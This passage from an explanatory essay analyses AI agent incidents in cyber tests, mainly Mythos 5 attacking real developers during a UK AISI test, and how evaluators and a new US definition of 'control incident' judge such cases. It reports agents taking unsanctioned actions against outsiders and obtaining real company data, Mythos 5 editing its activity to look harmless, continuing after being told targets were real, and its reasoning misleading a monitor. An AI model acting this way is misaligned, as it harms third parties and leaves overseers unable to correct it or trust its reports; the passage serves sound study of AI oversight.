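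The maintainer's refusal is some evidence of how convincing the agent was, but not of its alignment, because the agent would have done exactly the same up to that point if the maintainer had been tired or careless. Its later conduct counts against its alignment. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

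Luck also limited the damage from the software that Mythos 5 published in Anthropic's test. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security companies checking new software for threats. Ordinary users could also have installed it in the hour before the registry removed it. In its July report, Anthropic said the Opus 4.7 case had the most serious impact, because the model had obtained several hundred rows of a real company's data. But when Anthropic assessed the models' conduct in September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5.

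AISI's tests provide another comparison between models. The table is calculated from its figures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 |

Mythos 5 looks much worse than the others, but these are not 122 independent trials. Most of the unsanctioned actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. The five other models may also have been less able to carry out such a plan, in which case they deserve no credit for not doing so.

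AISI accepted part of the blame. It had deliberately opened the internet connection so that agents could download tools, and had not specifically told them not to use it for anything else. Faulty instructions also led some agents to believe the challenge had no permitted solution. But in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty instructions cannot explain everything. OpenAI was harsher about its own model than AISI's general description would suggest. According to Henrys, it said both of the model's unapproved actions used the internet in ways the instructions prohibited.

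AISI has interests on both sides. It designed the tests and relies on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily, but it also exists to find dangerous behaviour.

### What a quiet record proves

Most tests end without an incident, but this is evidence of good conduct only if the model had a chance to misbehave. Suppose an evaluator thinks a system is equally likely to be careful or reckless. Suppose also that a reckless system with an open connection and a task it cannot solve attacks an outsider in 80% of runs, and a careful one does so in 10%. On a sealed network, neither can reach an outsider.

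| Quiet runs | Probability that the system is careful |
|---|---|
| 100 runs, all on a sealed network | 50% |
| 100 runs, each with a 1% chance of an opening | 67% |
| 5 runs, all with an opening | Over 99.9% |

In the first row, the system would have harmed no outsider whatever its character, so a record without incidents meets Holmström's condition for a worthless signal. An evaluator who does not know how many runs gave the system an opening cannot tell which row applies. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate does not show that the models behaved well in the other runs. Anthropic selected the runs because a model could have reached the internet, and it has not said how many involved both an open connection and a reason to use it.

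A sealed test can still produce evidence about a system if the evaluator records its repeated attempts to get out, even if the network stops every one. But someone has to review the records. Anthropic missed its January incident until August, and the two organisations it first managed to contact had not noticed the attacks on them. AISI has been auditing its own past tests for similar behaviour, and iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* puts the material at close to four million messages.

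The model's explanations can also hide bad conduct. When Anthropic ran one of its automatic monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the targets were simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that incident reports should separate what an agent did from what investigators think it intended, and that an agent's account of itself cannot replace records kept by other systems.

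### The October review and a definition based on conduct

In October, Anthropic and AISI published further analysis of the July tests. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic found Mythos 5 hard to redirect once it had started the attack. Telling the model that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people did little to help. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the model began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the run, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

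This is stronger evidence about alignment than the attack itself, because every model in the comparison faced the same situation. It also weakens the excuse that the attack was due entirely to a false belief about the internet. In Anthropic's earlier replays, Mythos 5 abandoned its original plan once it was told plainly that the target was real, but in the AISI case it often acknowledged the possible harm and continued. AISI also found that other models carried out similar unauthorised attacks in simulations, so the problem is probably not unique to Mythos 5.

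That same month, the American government adopted a way to classify such cases. On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach the operator's limits or oversight. The limits can be implicit, and the agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a weakness that human error created.

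This definition does not require harm, so the AISI attack would count even though the maintainer refused the code. An open connection would not excuse a model that ignored limits it should have understood. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that fell short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies ask companies to share both incidents and near misses with them.

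The definition removes luck in the consequences but not in the opportunity. A reckless model on a well-sealed network may breach nothing and so be missing from a count of incidents that would immediately include an equally reckless model on a faulty network. Investigators will also have to decide what counts as an instruction. Anthropic told its models to attack a fictional company without telling them which systems were off limits, so a company that wanted to protect its model's reputation could argue that the attacks were partly instructed.

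In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the practices are written for AI developers and overlook the organisations their agents attack. His company would gain if more of those organisations bought protection, but the objection is fair. By his count, about half of roughly 30 disclosed cases reached an outside party. A company that has lost customer records needs to know what an agent took, and may want compensation, whether the agent was reckless or misled by a badly built test.
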